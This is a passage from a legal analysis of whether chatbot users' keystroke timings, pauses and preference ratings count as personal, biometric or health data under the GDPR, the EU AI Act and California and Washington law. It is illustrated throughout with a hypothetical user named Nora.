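Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises what it calls a recurring tendency to treat purely hypothetical means of identification as legally relevant. Breyer is open to this criticism because the court relied on what a website operator could do after an attack that might never happen.

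On either reading, behavioural logs are personal data when held by the chatbot company, its vendor or a buyer of the whole business. The two readings give different answers mainly for independent researchers, and for anyone who buys part of the business and receives codes without a key.

### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposed text, information would not be personal data for a holder that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal data for that holder.

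The first part is close to what the CJEU said about coded data in EDPS v SRB. The second part goes further and is hard to reconcile with Scania, where a recipient's ability to identify people made the numbers indirectly personal for the company that passed them on. A university with Nora's coded log could have shared it with a partner able to identify the person behind it, while treating the log as anonymous in its own hands. A vendor that couldn't identify anyone itself might also have used the new wording to argue that it held no personal data, although the EDPB's reasons for the processor rule would still apply.

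The Commission also proposed a new Article 41a, which would have let it specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal data for certain holders.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposed change to the definition of personal data in a joint opinion in February 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they recommended that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also argued that the Commission shouldn't decide what counts as personal data after pseudonymisation, because that decision determines where the GDPR applies. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the change would significantly narrow the concept.

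Governments were also unconvinced and deleted both the new definition and Article 41a in their first compromise text, as Agence Europe reports in *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the deletions.

Some member states still wanted binding text on pseudonymisation. In April the Council's presidency, the country that chairs its meetings, proposed a new Article 29a and explained it in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Part of the article would move the GDPR's wording about "means reasonably likely to be used" from the preamble into the body. The rest would require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents anyone but the controller from identifying people. The opinion wouldn't directly bind companies or national regulators, but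 the presidency noted that the same procedure could eventually lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

This gave the job of interpreting EDPS v SRB to the regulators instead of the Commission. By June, the draft preamble said companies should assess identifiability by their "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". Truth on the Market welcomed that phrase but regretted that it was no longer in a binding article.

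The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and negotiations can't begin until it does. Members of the Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. The existing definition remains in force in the meantime.

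## When typing patterns are biometric data in Europe

The GDPR has stricter rules for some biometric data, and two similar provisions determine whether those rules cover Nora's typing records. Article 4(14) defines biometric data, and Article 9(1) prohibits processing it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A typing record can meet the definition without falling under the prohibition.

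### The definition in four parts

*AI Act’s ripple effect on biometric data* (Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, 2024) divides the definition into four parts. Biometric data must be personal data, result from "specific technical processing", relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification.

The first part of the definition requires biometric data to be personal data, so the same identifiability test applies. If a university holds coded typing records and has no realistic way to identify Nora, the records aren't biometric data for the university, however distinctive her typing rhythm is.

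Typing clearly counts as a behavioural characteristic. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives "the way someone types" as an example in its current guidance, *Key data protection concepts*. Krausová (2018) adds in *Online Behavior Recognition* that the activity must come from the person and not the device, so a log of how long a text box froze wouldn't qualify. But a company can't take a typing template outside the definition of biometric data by adding the user's browser type, because the processing doesn't have to relate only to the user's behaviour.

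Krausová would count much more than typing as biometric data. In one experiment she cites, researchers identified up to 87% of 3,800 internet users from their online behaviour. By her reasoning, a profile of when Nora logs in and how she uses the chatbot could also qualify if it distinguished Nora from other users.

The GDPR doesn't define "specific technical processing". Jasserand (2016), in *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*, explains the phrase through the stages of a recognition system. In her view, technical processing produces both the captured sample, such as an image of a fingerprint, and the template made from it, but not the bodily trait itself. For typing, the trait is the way Nora moves her fingers, and the sample is the list of key times, so on this account even a plain list could pass this part of the test.

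Recital 51, in the GDPR's preamble, suggests that a list of key times isn't biometric data if nobody has analysed it. It says photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them "through a specific technical means allowing the unique identification or authentication" of a person. The ICO similarly gives the example of a voice recording that someone analyses with software to detect tone, pitch and accent. Unanalysed key times are more like the unprocessed photograph or recording. Recitals aren't binding, and Article 4(14) itself names "facial images" as an example of biometric data, but the recital is still the best guide the GDPR offers on this point.

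It is unclear how much analysis is needed. Subtracting the time Nora pressed the "h" from the time she released it gives 96 milliseconds, a figure an engineer might want for reasons unrelated to her. Storing the timings that best distinguish her from other people is much closer to what the recital describes.

The last part of the definition is the hardest for typing data to meet. Jasserand takes "allow" to cover one-to-many identification and "confirm" to cover one-to-one verification. The European Commission's original proposal had only "allow". Adding "confirm" matters for typing because typing systems verify people fairly well but can rarely pick one person out of thousands.

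"Unique" identification can't require infallibility. Jasserand points out that nobody has proved that two people never share a fingerprint, and that all biometric recognition relies on probabilities. The GDPR sets no maximum error rate. Krausová would include any system that can tell a person apart from everyone else enrolled in it, because excluding less accurate systems would help companies avoid their obligations. Jasserand proposes a stricter test, which requires the data to relate to someone already identified, not merely identifiable. Nora's typing while logged in would meet that test, but her typing in a private window might not until the company found a match.

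### The extra condition in Article 9

Health data is special category data whatever a company does with it. Biometric data joins the special categories only through its use.

Suppose the company runs Nora's keystrokes through a recognition network and keeps the resulting template. It uses the template only to adjust for her typing speed when estimating how strongly she prefers one answer to another. Under the ICO's approach, the template is biometric data because it could identify her, but it isn't special category data because the company doesn't use it to identify her. If the security team starts using the same template to check who is logged in, Article 9 applies from that point.

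According to Jasserand, the Commission's 2012 proposal left biometric data off the list of special categories, the European Parliament added it in 2014 without any condition, and the condition about purpose appeared near the end of the final negotiations. She found little in the record to explain it. Sumer and colleagues criticise the result because it protects people against identification but not against what might later happen to a large store of biometric data, such as police use.

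Biometric data outside Article 9(1) is still personal data, so a company needs an ordinary legal ground to process it. Whether data counts as biometric can also matter under national law, because Article 9(4) lets EU countries add their own conditions for biometric data. France has used this power for biometrics at work. Employers there must assess the risks and update the assessment at least every three years, according to the ICO's report *Biometrics* (2022).

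### Capacity to identify, or use to identify

Lawyers disagree about whether the definition of biometric data itself depends on purpose. Some say data is biometric if it could identify someone, whatever the company intends, while others say the company must actually process it to identify someone.

The ICO treats data as biometric if it can uniquely identify someone, whether or not it is used that way. Its guidance ties the definition to "qualities of the information itself, not how you use it". The GDPR's wording supports this, because "allow" describes what the data makes possible. Article 9(1) also adds "for the purpose of" identification, which would be largely redundant if the definition already required that purpose. Recital 51 refers to technical means "allowing" identification, which also suggests that the definition depends on what the data can do.

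Krausová argues that a company may build a behavioural profile for marketing and later discover that the profile can be used to recognise people. She would treat the profile as biometric data once this is possible, even if the company never planned it, and she thinks companies should keep checking whether it is. Her article isn't entirely consistent, though, since at one point she describes biometric data as data used for the purpose of unique identification.

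The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, includes purpose in the definition of biometric data. According to *Spanish supervisory authority's approach to biometrics*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AEPD considers the nature of the data, the technical processing, and whether someone processes the data to identify people uniquely. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a practitioner's commentary, takes the same position. Jasserand also reads "allowing or confirming" as describing the purposes for which people use biometric traits.

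The text also gives this reading some support. Data can't "confirm" who someone is until a system compares it with something. Recital 51 also excludes ordinary photographs, although anyone with facial recognition software could identify a person from a clear one. That exclusion would make little sense if the capacity to identify someone were enough.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the recital excludes photographs for lack of technical processing, not for lack of purpose. The capacity reading can exclude them on the same ground if the test is whether the data can identify someone after the processing already done. If possible further processing also counted, every detailed keystroke log would be biometric data. With that limit, the capacity reading fits the GDPR better because it makes neither provision redundant.

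### Does verification count as identification?

Article 9(1) mentions identifying people but not verifying who they are. A system that checks whether Nora is the person typing on her own account only verifies her identity, so the prohibition may not cover it.

Some scholars, including Els Kindt, have argued that Article 9(1) of the GDPR does not cover biometric data used only to verify someone's identity. Recital 51 refers to "unique identification or authentication", which suggests that the two are different, and Article 9(1) repeats only the first. Jasserand argues that verification is covered, because Article 4(14) includes data that "confirm" unique identification and she considers verification a way of doing this. She acknowledges that the recital leaves some doubt.

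The AEPD used to hold that verification was not processing of special category data. It changed its position after the EDPB's guidelines on police use of facial recognition treated both identification and verification as such processing. The EDPB adopted the final version on 26 April 2023, and Taylor Wessing dates the AEPD's new position from that day. Although the guidelines cover only facial recognition by police, their reasoning about what verification involves applies equally to a typing template.

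The change also leaves the second step of the AEPD's two-step test with almost nothing to exclude. The first step already requires that the purpose be unique identification, and the second step used to exclude verification but no longer does. Under this test, nearly all biometric data is therefore special category data. The ICO's approach leaves some data that is biometric but not special category, such as the template that the company uses only to adjust for Nora's typing speed.

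### What official bodies have said about typing

European regulators have long regarded typing as a possible biometric trait. *Avis 3/2012 sur l’évolution des technologies biométriques* (2012), an opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, lists keystroke analysis among behavioural techniques, alongside handwritten signatures and gait. The Working Party accepted that measuring such traits involves some probability. But it was interpreting the 1995 directive, which neither defined biometric data nor made it a special category, so the list doesn't show that typing meets either of today's tests.

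The Article 29 Working Party also described a third function, categorisation, in which a system assigns someone to a group without identifying them. Its example was an advertising screen that chooses adverts by the viewer's age or sex. A chatbot that sorts users into "hesitant" and "confident" from their typing does something similar. The GDPR's definition of biometric data covers only data that allows or confirms identification, so using typing data to sort people doesn't by itself make it biometric. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without that requirement.

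The ICO made the same distinction in its 2022 report, naming keystroke analysis for "classification and inferences" as a technique that may fall outside the legal definition of biometric data. It also suggested that such uses therefore fall outside UK data protection law. That is too broad, because data about Nora's typing can be personal data without being biometric. Under the ICO's more careful current guidance, an organisation whose data doesn't meet the biometric criteria must still check whether the data is personal.

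Banking regulators have gone further in accepting that typing can confirm who someone is. EU payment law often requires customers to provide two kinds of proof from among something they know, something they possess and something they are. In a 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority listed keystroke dynamics among the traits that can serve as the third kind, which the law calls inherence. The authority was applying payment law, not classifying data under the GDPR, and Sumer and colleagues consider inherence broader than the GDPR's idea of biometric data. The listing is still useful evidence that typing can "confirm" identity, although a bank must combine it with another proof, such as a password.

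### Three versions of Nora's log

The next table shows how both readings of the definition, and then Article 9(1), apply to three uses of Nora's session. The last row adds the template that allows for her typing speed.

| What the company keeps and why | Biometric on the capacity reading? | Biometric on the use reading? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key times, for debugging | Probably not | No | No |
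| A typing template, to detect account sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if verification counts |
| Pause lengths, only as preference labels | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| A typing template, only to allow for typing speed | Yes | No | No |

The log of raw key times from Nora's prompt has plenty of time stamps for a recognition system to use. But the engineers are using it to find out why the text box freezes, and nobody has extracted the features that distinguish her. If a court followed Jasserand and treated the log as a biometric sample, it might be biometric data under the capacity reading. It still wouldn't be special category data while the company used it only for debugging.

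The answer changes if the security team copies the log to build templates. In the UK it could change a little earlier, because the ICO applies the stricter rules to biometric data that an organisation uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. A company that stores key times while planning a recognition system would have trouble relying on debugging as its purpose.

*Don't press too hard*, an article on behavioural biometrics by the law firm William Fry, describes systems that build a profile from a user's typing rhythm and cursor movement, then compare each new interaction with it to estimate whether the user is who they claim to be. A chatbot company could use the same method to check whether Nora shares her subscription.

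Suppose someone else is typing in 5% of the sessions on Nora's account, and the system has an equal error rate of 3%. When the typing matches her template, the typist is Nora 99.8% of the time. When it doesn't match, the typist is someone else only 63% of the time, so the company would be unwise to suspend accounts on a mismatch alone. A match together with her login is good confirmation that she is typing.

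To count users by their typing, the company must distinguish Nora's typing from everyone else's. That is what identification means in data protection law, even if the company only wants a count and has no interest in who the users are. The company could avoid the problem by counting devices or simultaneous logins.

If Nora's brother borrows her account, the system measures his typing too. The ICO treats this as processing even if the measurements exist for only a fraction of a second. Nora can't consent for him. Whether his sample is biometric data about him is less certain, because a mismatch shows only that he isn't Nora, and Jasserand would regard a person who matches nothing as unidentified.

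He may also have been using the account when the company built the template. Krausová argues that a profile that mixes several people by mistake isn't a biometric template. A company can hardly rely on this argument, because it builds the template before it knows whether anyone is sharing the account.

The company records that Nora paused for seven seconds, turns this into a label such as "uncertain", and uses the label to train a reward model. A single pause is too common to identify her, and the label is even less distinctive.

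Some training methods compare each person's response times with that person's usual times, so the company may store a profile of how quickly each user tends to decide. If a long history of pauses made the profile detailed enough to recognise people, it would be biometric data on the capacity reading. It would still not be special category data while the company used it only for training. A company can reduce this risk by deleting the profile after producing the labels.

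### Decisions on faces and keyboards

The six AEPD opinions and cases that Taylor Wessing lists all concern facial recognition. The French regulator did not cite Article 9 in the case about keyboard inactivity. The German ruling on a keylogger came in 2017, before the GDPR applied. These cases don't settle whether a typing template is special category data, or how accurate a typing system must be before Article 9 covers it.

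Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) fined a supermarket chain €3.15 million, later reduced to €2.52 million, for using facial recognition to look for people subject to restraining orders protecting the company or its staff. In the facial recognition cases it examined, the AEPD also rejected companies' arguments that Spanish laws on money laundering, private security or working hours gave them an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. It concluded that only explicit consent would be suitable in those cases.

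A more recent Spanish case is closer to account sharing because it involves a stored template. Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* reports that the AEPD fined Yoti, which runs a digital identity app, €950,000 for its handling of biometric and other data. AVPA, a trade association for age-verification companies, has criticised what appears to be the same decision. AVPA says the AEPD reasoned that a face template is special category data if an app creates it at registration, keeps it, and uses it to confirm the user's identity at each later transaction. Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* reports that the case was before the Spanish courts when AVPA asked the EDPB for guidance on Article 9 and biometric authentication.

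A typing template used to detect account sharing works the same way, since the company creates it, keeps it and compares it with each new session. A chatbot company could argue that typing is much less accurate than a face scan. But users normally know when an app is scanning their face, while a chatbot can measure typing without any visible sign. The ICO identified transparency as the main data protection risk of keystroke logging for similar reasons. Without a ruling on typing, a company that wants to verify users this way would take a considerable risk by assuming that Article 9 doesn't apply.

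## When behaviour reveals health, emotion or opinions

Article 9 of the GDPR can also apply to typing data that a company never uses to identify anyone. When Nora is logged in, the company already knows who she is, but it may learn something new about her from her typing, such as whether she has a movement disorder. Besides biometric data used for identification, the article protects data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, among other things. A record can fall into one of these other categories even if thousands of people type the same way.

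### Signs of illness in typing

Parkinson's disease affects the movement of the fingers, so it can change how long someone holds down each key. Researchers usually report how well a system detects the disease from typing as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the system gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1. Sensitivity is the share of patients the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag.

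*Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pools 25 studies. Across 29 models for detecting Parkinson's, the AUC was 0.85, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so these averages poorly predict how another system would perform. Ten models for mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease had an AUC of 0.84, but their sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

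There is much less evidence about psychiatric conditions, the group that includes depression. The meta-analysis found only four models. Their pooled AUC of 0.90 is the highest of the three groups, but four models are too few to show that typing reveals depression better than it reveals Parkinson's. None of these figures measures stress, which can come and go within a day.

*High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* reports one of the best results for detecting Parkinson's from typing. The researchers recorded 103 people, 32 of whom had mild Parkinson's, as they typed over an extended period. Sensitivity was 92% to 100% and specificity was 95% to 100%. The method needs fewer than 400 typed words, or about ten prompts as long as Nora's. It can't by itself tell Parkinson's from other conditions that affect movement.

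Accuracy was lower when people typed at home, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use. In *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson's Disease via Natural Typing Interaction*, researchers tested neuroQWERTY, a system they had built from hold times recorded in a clinic, on people using their own computers. Of the 30 patients and 30 healthy people recruited, 52 typed enough to assess. The AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.83 in the clinic, and sensitivity and specificity were 73% and 69%. The system's scores also correlated less strongly with a standard rating of motor symptoms at home (0.34) than in the clinic (0.50), according to *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology to Measure Free-Living Symptom*.

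*Touchscreen typing-pattern analysis for detecting fine motor skills decline* covers 33 people typing short pieces of text, which resembles chat. However, the system also used how hard they pressed, which a chatbot may not receive. *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker* describes research that analyses key timing and autocorrect use but not the words typed. The review presents it as plausible that such data could reveal cognitive problems, which falls well short of a diagnosis.

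### The same test on a million users

About half the people in the home study had Parkinson's. The share would be tiny among chatbot users, so most of the people a system flagged would be healthy. The table assumes that 5,000 of a million users have the disease, and its last row uses the lowest figures from the high-accuracy study.

| Accuracy | Patients flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of flagged people with Parkinson's |
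|---|---|---|---|
| neuroQWERTY at home | 3,650 | 308,450 | 1.2% |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 4,300 | 169,150 | 2.5% |
| High-accuracy study | 4,600 | 49,750 | 8.5% |

At the accuracy achieved in home use, a company that told flagged users they had Parkinson's would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Accuracy could be even lower in chat sessions, because people paste text, switch devices and write in short bursts.

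A company can infer more if it has the text as well as the typing data. Suppose 5% of people who ask a question like Nora's have Parkinson's. If the home system flags one of them based on their typing, the chance that they have it roughly doubles, to 11%. Most of what the company knows about Nora still comes from her words.

### Three judgments on inferred data

The CJEU has ruled three times since 2022 on data that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. None of the cases involved typing.

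The first, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (CJEU, 2022), known as OT, came from Lithuania, where the heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests. A state ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing data from which readers could deduce this counted as processing special category data.

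Article 9 covers data from which someone's health can be deduced, as well as data from which their political opinions can be deduced. It refers to data "revealing" political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's health status.

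Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023) concerned behavioural data that Meta collected about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linked to their accounts. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if this data allows sensitive information to be revealed, and thought that a visit might sometimes be enough even if the user typed nothing. It makes no difference whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. The CJEU left the German court to check whether the data "actually allow" such information to be revealed.

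In Lindenapotheke, a pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines that don't require a prescription on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the orders contained health data. Advocate General Szpunar advised the CJEU that they did not (Fratini, 2024), but the court disagreed (CJEU, 2024). It was enough that the orders were "capable of revealing" someone's health through deduction, even though the link to the customer was only probable because the customer might be buying for somebody else.

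### Does anyone have to draw the inference?

Under these judgments, data can be health data even if the company neither draws nor intends to draw an inference about someone's health. A company that keeps Nora's key times only for debugging can cite that purpose to show it isn't using biometric data to identify her, but that doesn't stop the key times from being health data.

The judgments are less clear about how strong the link to health must be. In Lindenapotheke, the link between a medicine and the condition it treats was well established, and the doubt was about who would take it. The partner's name in the other case was also strong evidence of sexual orientation. Neither case involved a statistical signal that is usually wrong.

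"Capable of revealing" can hardly cover every faint clue. A surname can hint at ethnic origin, so if faint clues counted, almost every customer list would fall under Article 9. But the court has set no minimum strength for the clue, and a company can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that its inferences are often mistaken. The most sensible approach is to ask first whether the data supports any conclusion about health. If it does, Article 9 applies even when the conclusion is wrong in a particular case.

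The next table applies this to Nora's seven-second pause and to the longer typing record it belongs to.

| What the company holds | What someone could deduce | Health data? |
|---|---|---|
| The length of the pause and a session code | She stopped typing for seven seconds | No |
| The pause and the prompt, matched | She hesitated before "Parkinson's" | Yes |
| A year of her key times, never analysed | With a trained model, a weak sign of a movement disorder | Unsettled |
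| "Possible movement disorder", saved to her account | A conclusion about her health | Yes, even if wrong |

Nora might have paused because she was afraid, unsure of the spelling or interrupted by a phone call, so the pause alone supports no conclusion about her health. The answer changes in the second row mainly because the prompt describes her symptoms, which makes it health data even without the pause. Once the company links the pause to the prompt, the pause becomes a detail about how she asked a medical question.

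The way a company collects data can also create this problem. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the CJEU held that if sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and can't be separated at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. Processing any of it is then prohibited unless an exception applies. A tool that records whole sessions as a single stream of words and timings collects data this way. Capture code that sends only the timings probably doesn't, although the company could still match them with the prompt later.

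The year of unanalysed key times is the hardest case. Given the accuracy neuroQWERTY achieved at home, it is hard to say that the data "actually allow" anyone to learn whether Nora has Parkinson's. The argument for treating the timings as health data would be much stronger if the company had a better detector or combined them with her questions about shaky hands. As with identifiability, the status of an old log could therefore change even if its contents stay the same.

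Nora's deleted sentence, which gives her father's diagnosis, does not raise this difficulty. The court said in Lindenapotheke that an order for medicine can reveal the health of another identifiable person, for example if the customer mentions a family member. The diagnosis is therefore health data about her father if he is identifiable, and perhaps about Nora too.

### Opinions in clicks and edits

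Preference data records how people react to answers, and some answers are about politics or religion. Suppose Nora asks for arguments about immigration, gives a thumbs down to every answer that favours more of it and deletes the paragraphs sympathetic to it from a draft. One thumbs down could mean that the answer was too long, but fifty in the same direction are good evidence of a political opinion. Under OT, it doesn't matter that she never stated that opinion. A preference for short answers or statistics is not protected in this way.

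The risk is greatest when a company summarises each user's history for a personalised reward model. Telling the system to leave out politics may not remove that risk. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis warns in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that removing sensitive categories from a database may not take it outside Article 9, because a machine-learning system can use other data as a proxy. For example, a summary might omit Nora's politics but record which newspapers she likes the chatbot to cite, which could indicate her political views.

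Article 9's exception for data that people have manifestly made public doesn't cover ratings in a private chat. The CJEU held that clicking Facebook's "Like" button falls under the exception only if the user has clearly chosen to show that activity to an unlimited number of people, and someone who rates a chatbot's answer has not made that choice.

### Emotion and the AI Act

Article 9 doesn't list emotions, so a record that Nora seemed frustrated is ordinary personal data unless it also points to something like depression. Hungary's data protection authority took a similar approach in its 2022 case against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices. It found that the bank had breached the GDPR and ordered it to stop the emotion analysis, but didn't explicitly classify the voice data as biometric, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU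 AI Act*.

The EU's AI Act directly regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data resembles the GDPR's but leaves out the requirement that the data "allow or confirm" unique identification. Typing rhythm too ordinary to distinguish one user from others could therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

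Recital 14 of the AI Act weakens that reading because it calls for interpreting biometric data "in the light of" the GDPR's concept, which would bring the identification requirement back. The European Commission treats the two definitions as different in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, and applies each under its own law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, objects that the Commission seems to have disregarded the recital. The Commission's view makes better sense of the rules on emotion, because a system can detect anger without being able to identify anyone. But the guidelines don't bind the courts.

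The AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings extra duties under a separate timetable. The ban therefore doesn't protect someone who uses a chatbot at home on their own account.

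For chatbots, much depends on what data an emotion is inferred from. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission's guidelines treat inferring workers' emotions from keystrokes as prohibited. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* says that inferring emotions from written text is outside the ban because text is not biometric data. An employer's chatbot may therefore infer that Nora is annoyed from her message "this is useless", but not from her typing faster. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a system combines the two.

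The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work could affect chatbot training. The Act lists satisfaction as an example of an emotion, and laboratories hope to learn something close to it from implicit feedback. Suppose a company estimates from typing rhythm how satisfied employees are with each answer and uses the estimates as rewards. It could argue that it is measuring the quality of the answer, not the employee's emotional state. That argument is risky because the guidelines treat attitude and emotion as equivalent to stop companies avoiding the ban by changing the terminology. A thumbs up is much safer because the employee states a view and the company doesn't have to measure any bodily or behavioural trait.

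The Act doesn't count tiredness or pain as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects tired typists. The medical exception doesn't extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout. The ban refers only to emotions, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers predicting that an employee intends to resign. The Act's examples of emotions don't include "hesitant", the label a chatbot might give Nora after her pause, but the list isn't exhaustive.

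### Inferences in California and Washington

California's privacy law focuses more on what a company has actually inferred. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes and similar traits. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, the state attorney general's office concluded that people have a right to see inferences a business generates internally, unless an exception applies (Bonta and Lee, 2022). California courts give such opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

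The opinion covers an inference only if the business draws it from a kind of information listed in the law, which includes online activity, and uses it to create a profile of the consumer. The underlying information can come from the person, a data broker or a public record. Bonta and Lee wrote that the law covers information collected "about" a consumer, which is broader than information collected from one. They were answering the argument that a business shouldn't have to disclose an inference because it generates the inference itself and doesn't collect it from the consumer.

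The profile condition excludes some inferences. In the opinion's example, a business works out a customer's full nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel, then deletes it without using it to predict anything about the customer. By analogy, a label such as "second answer better" is probably not a disclosable inference if a laboratory uses it once to train a general model and doesn't keep it with Nora's account. But a note that she "prefers not to read about Parkinson's" is a disclosable inference if the chatbot uses it to choose her answers.

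According to the opinion, the law protects trade secrets, but a company that withholds an inference on that ground must show that the inference itself is a secret. The company would have to tell Nora that it had labelled her "hesitant", though it could keep the algorithm that produced the label confidential.

Washington's My Health My Data Act is closer to the European approach because it deals specifically with health. It took effect on 31 March 2024, and three months later for small businesses, according to DWT's *State General Privacy Law Tracker*. It protects information that is reasonably linkable to a consumer and identifies their past, present or future health status. The Act's definitions, in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010*, include symptoms in health status, so Nora's prompt about her shaking hands would qualify if she lived in Washington.

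The Act also covers health information that a company derives from data unrelated to health, including by machine learning, and its definition of "collect" includes "infer". Such information counts only if the company processes the data to associate the consumer with a health condition or other health information. A year of Nora's key times would meet that requirement if the company ran a Parkinson's detector on them and attached the score to her account. The mere existence of such a detector isn't enough if nobody has analysed the data. The Act separately counts biometric data as health data, so a typing log could also qualify if it is biometric.

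Where a Washington company relies on consent, a user does not give it by accepting general terms of use or by pausing or closing a piece of content. The Act exempts research only if it is public or peer-reviewed, is in the public interest, and is approved and monitored by an independent ethics board. A laboratory that trained a commercial model on inferred health data would be unlikely to qualify. The Act also excludes people acting as employees, so it would not protect Nora if she asked her question on a work account as part of her job.

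## What US state laws define as personal and biometric information

The United States has no general federal consumer privacy law, so Nora's rights over her typing log depend largely on where she lives. California lists typing rhythm in its definition of biometric information, but Illinois, whose biometric law has led to far more private lawsuits than any other, does not.

### Personal information in California

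The CCPA's definitions are in section 1798.140 of California's Civil Code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) reprints the current text. The bill would have narrowed the exception for publicly available information without changing the definitions discussed here, but a committee held it back in August 2026.

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information as information that describes, identifies or relates to a particular consumer or household, that someone could reasonably link to one, even indirectly, or that is "reasonably capable of being associated with" one. A consumer is any California resident, so the law also protects someone who uses a chatbot at work. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 874* (2019) added the word "reasonably" before "capable." Without it, even a far-fetched way of associating a record with someone might have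 made that record personal information.

The definition's examples include information about a consumer's interaction with a website, application or advertisement. That covers almost everything in Nora's log, from the regenerate click to the seven-second pause. Such information is personal only if someone could reasonably link it to a consumer or household, so a daily total of regenerate clicks is not personal information. Collecting includes receiving information passively or "by observing the consumer's behavior", so the company collects more than what Nora chooses to submit.

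The reference to households matters when people share a computer. Suppose Nora and her brother live together and both use her laptop, and the log shows only the device code d-09. The company may not know which of them typed a prompt, but it can link the record to their household, so the record is personal information under California law.

California also sets a numerical threshold that the GDPR lacks. Its list of identifiers includes "probabilistic" ones, which identify a person or device with a certainty of "more probable than not". The earlier match among five people meets that threshold because it was right 89% of the time. With the same 3% error rate and 33 equally likely candidates, the probability that a match is right is 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 32 × 0.03), or 50.3%. With 34 candidates it drops to 49.5%, and the match is no longer a probabilistic identifier. The typing record could still be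 personal information, because the general test doesn't require better-than-even odds.

### From "can be used" to "is used"

The CCPA originally defined biometric information as physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics that "can be used" to establish someone's identity. California voters amended the law in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24. Since 2023, when the change took effect, the definition has covered characteristics that a company actually uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. Both versions list "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as an example.

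California has used, one after the other, the two tests for biometric data that European lawyers still debate. Its earlier definition covered data that could be used to identify someone, so a year of a chatbot user's keystroke timings was probably biometric information even if the company kept them only to find out why the text box froze. The current definition covers those timings only if the company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify the user.

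A 2022 proposal for a separate California biometric law, reprinted in LegiScan's *Title 1.81.7. Biometric Information*, would have covered traits that can be used, or are intended to be used, to identify a person. The proposal didn't become law, but it shows that California's legislators can, when they choose to, write a definition that covers traits capable of identifying someone even if nobody intends to use them that way.

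The change favours AI laboratories. A company that trains a reward model on typing rhythm but never tries to identify anyone isn't handling biometric information under California law, even though the definition lists typing rhythm.

One argument against this is that the sentence mentioning keystrokes says biometric information "includes" them, without repeating the condition about use. The sentence also covers voice recordings from which a voiceprint "can be extracted", which suggests that the possibility of extraction is enough. On that reading, everything on the list is biometric information regardless of how it is used.

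It makes more sense to read the list as examples of traits that count as biometric information when a company uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity. If the listed traits always counted, every company that records customer calls would hold biometric information, and the 2020 amendment would have changed nothing for the traits people care about most.

### Four words at the end of the list

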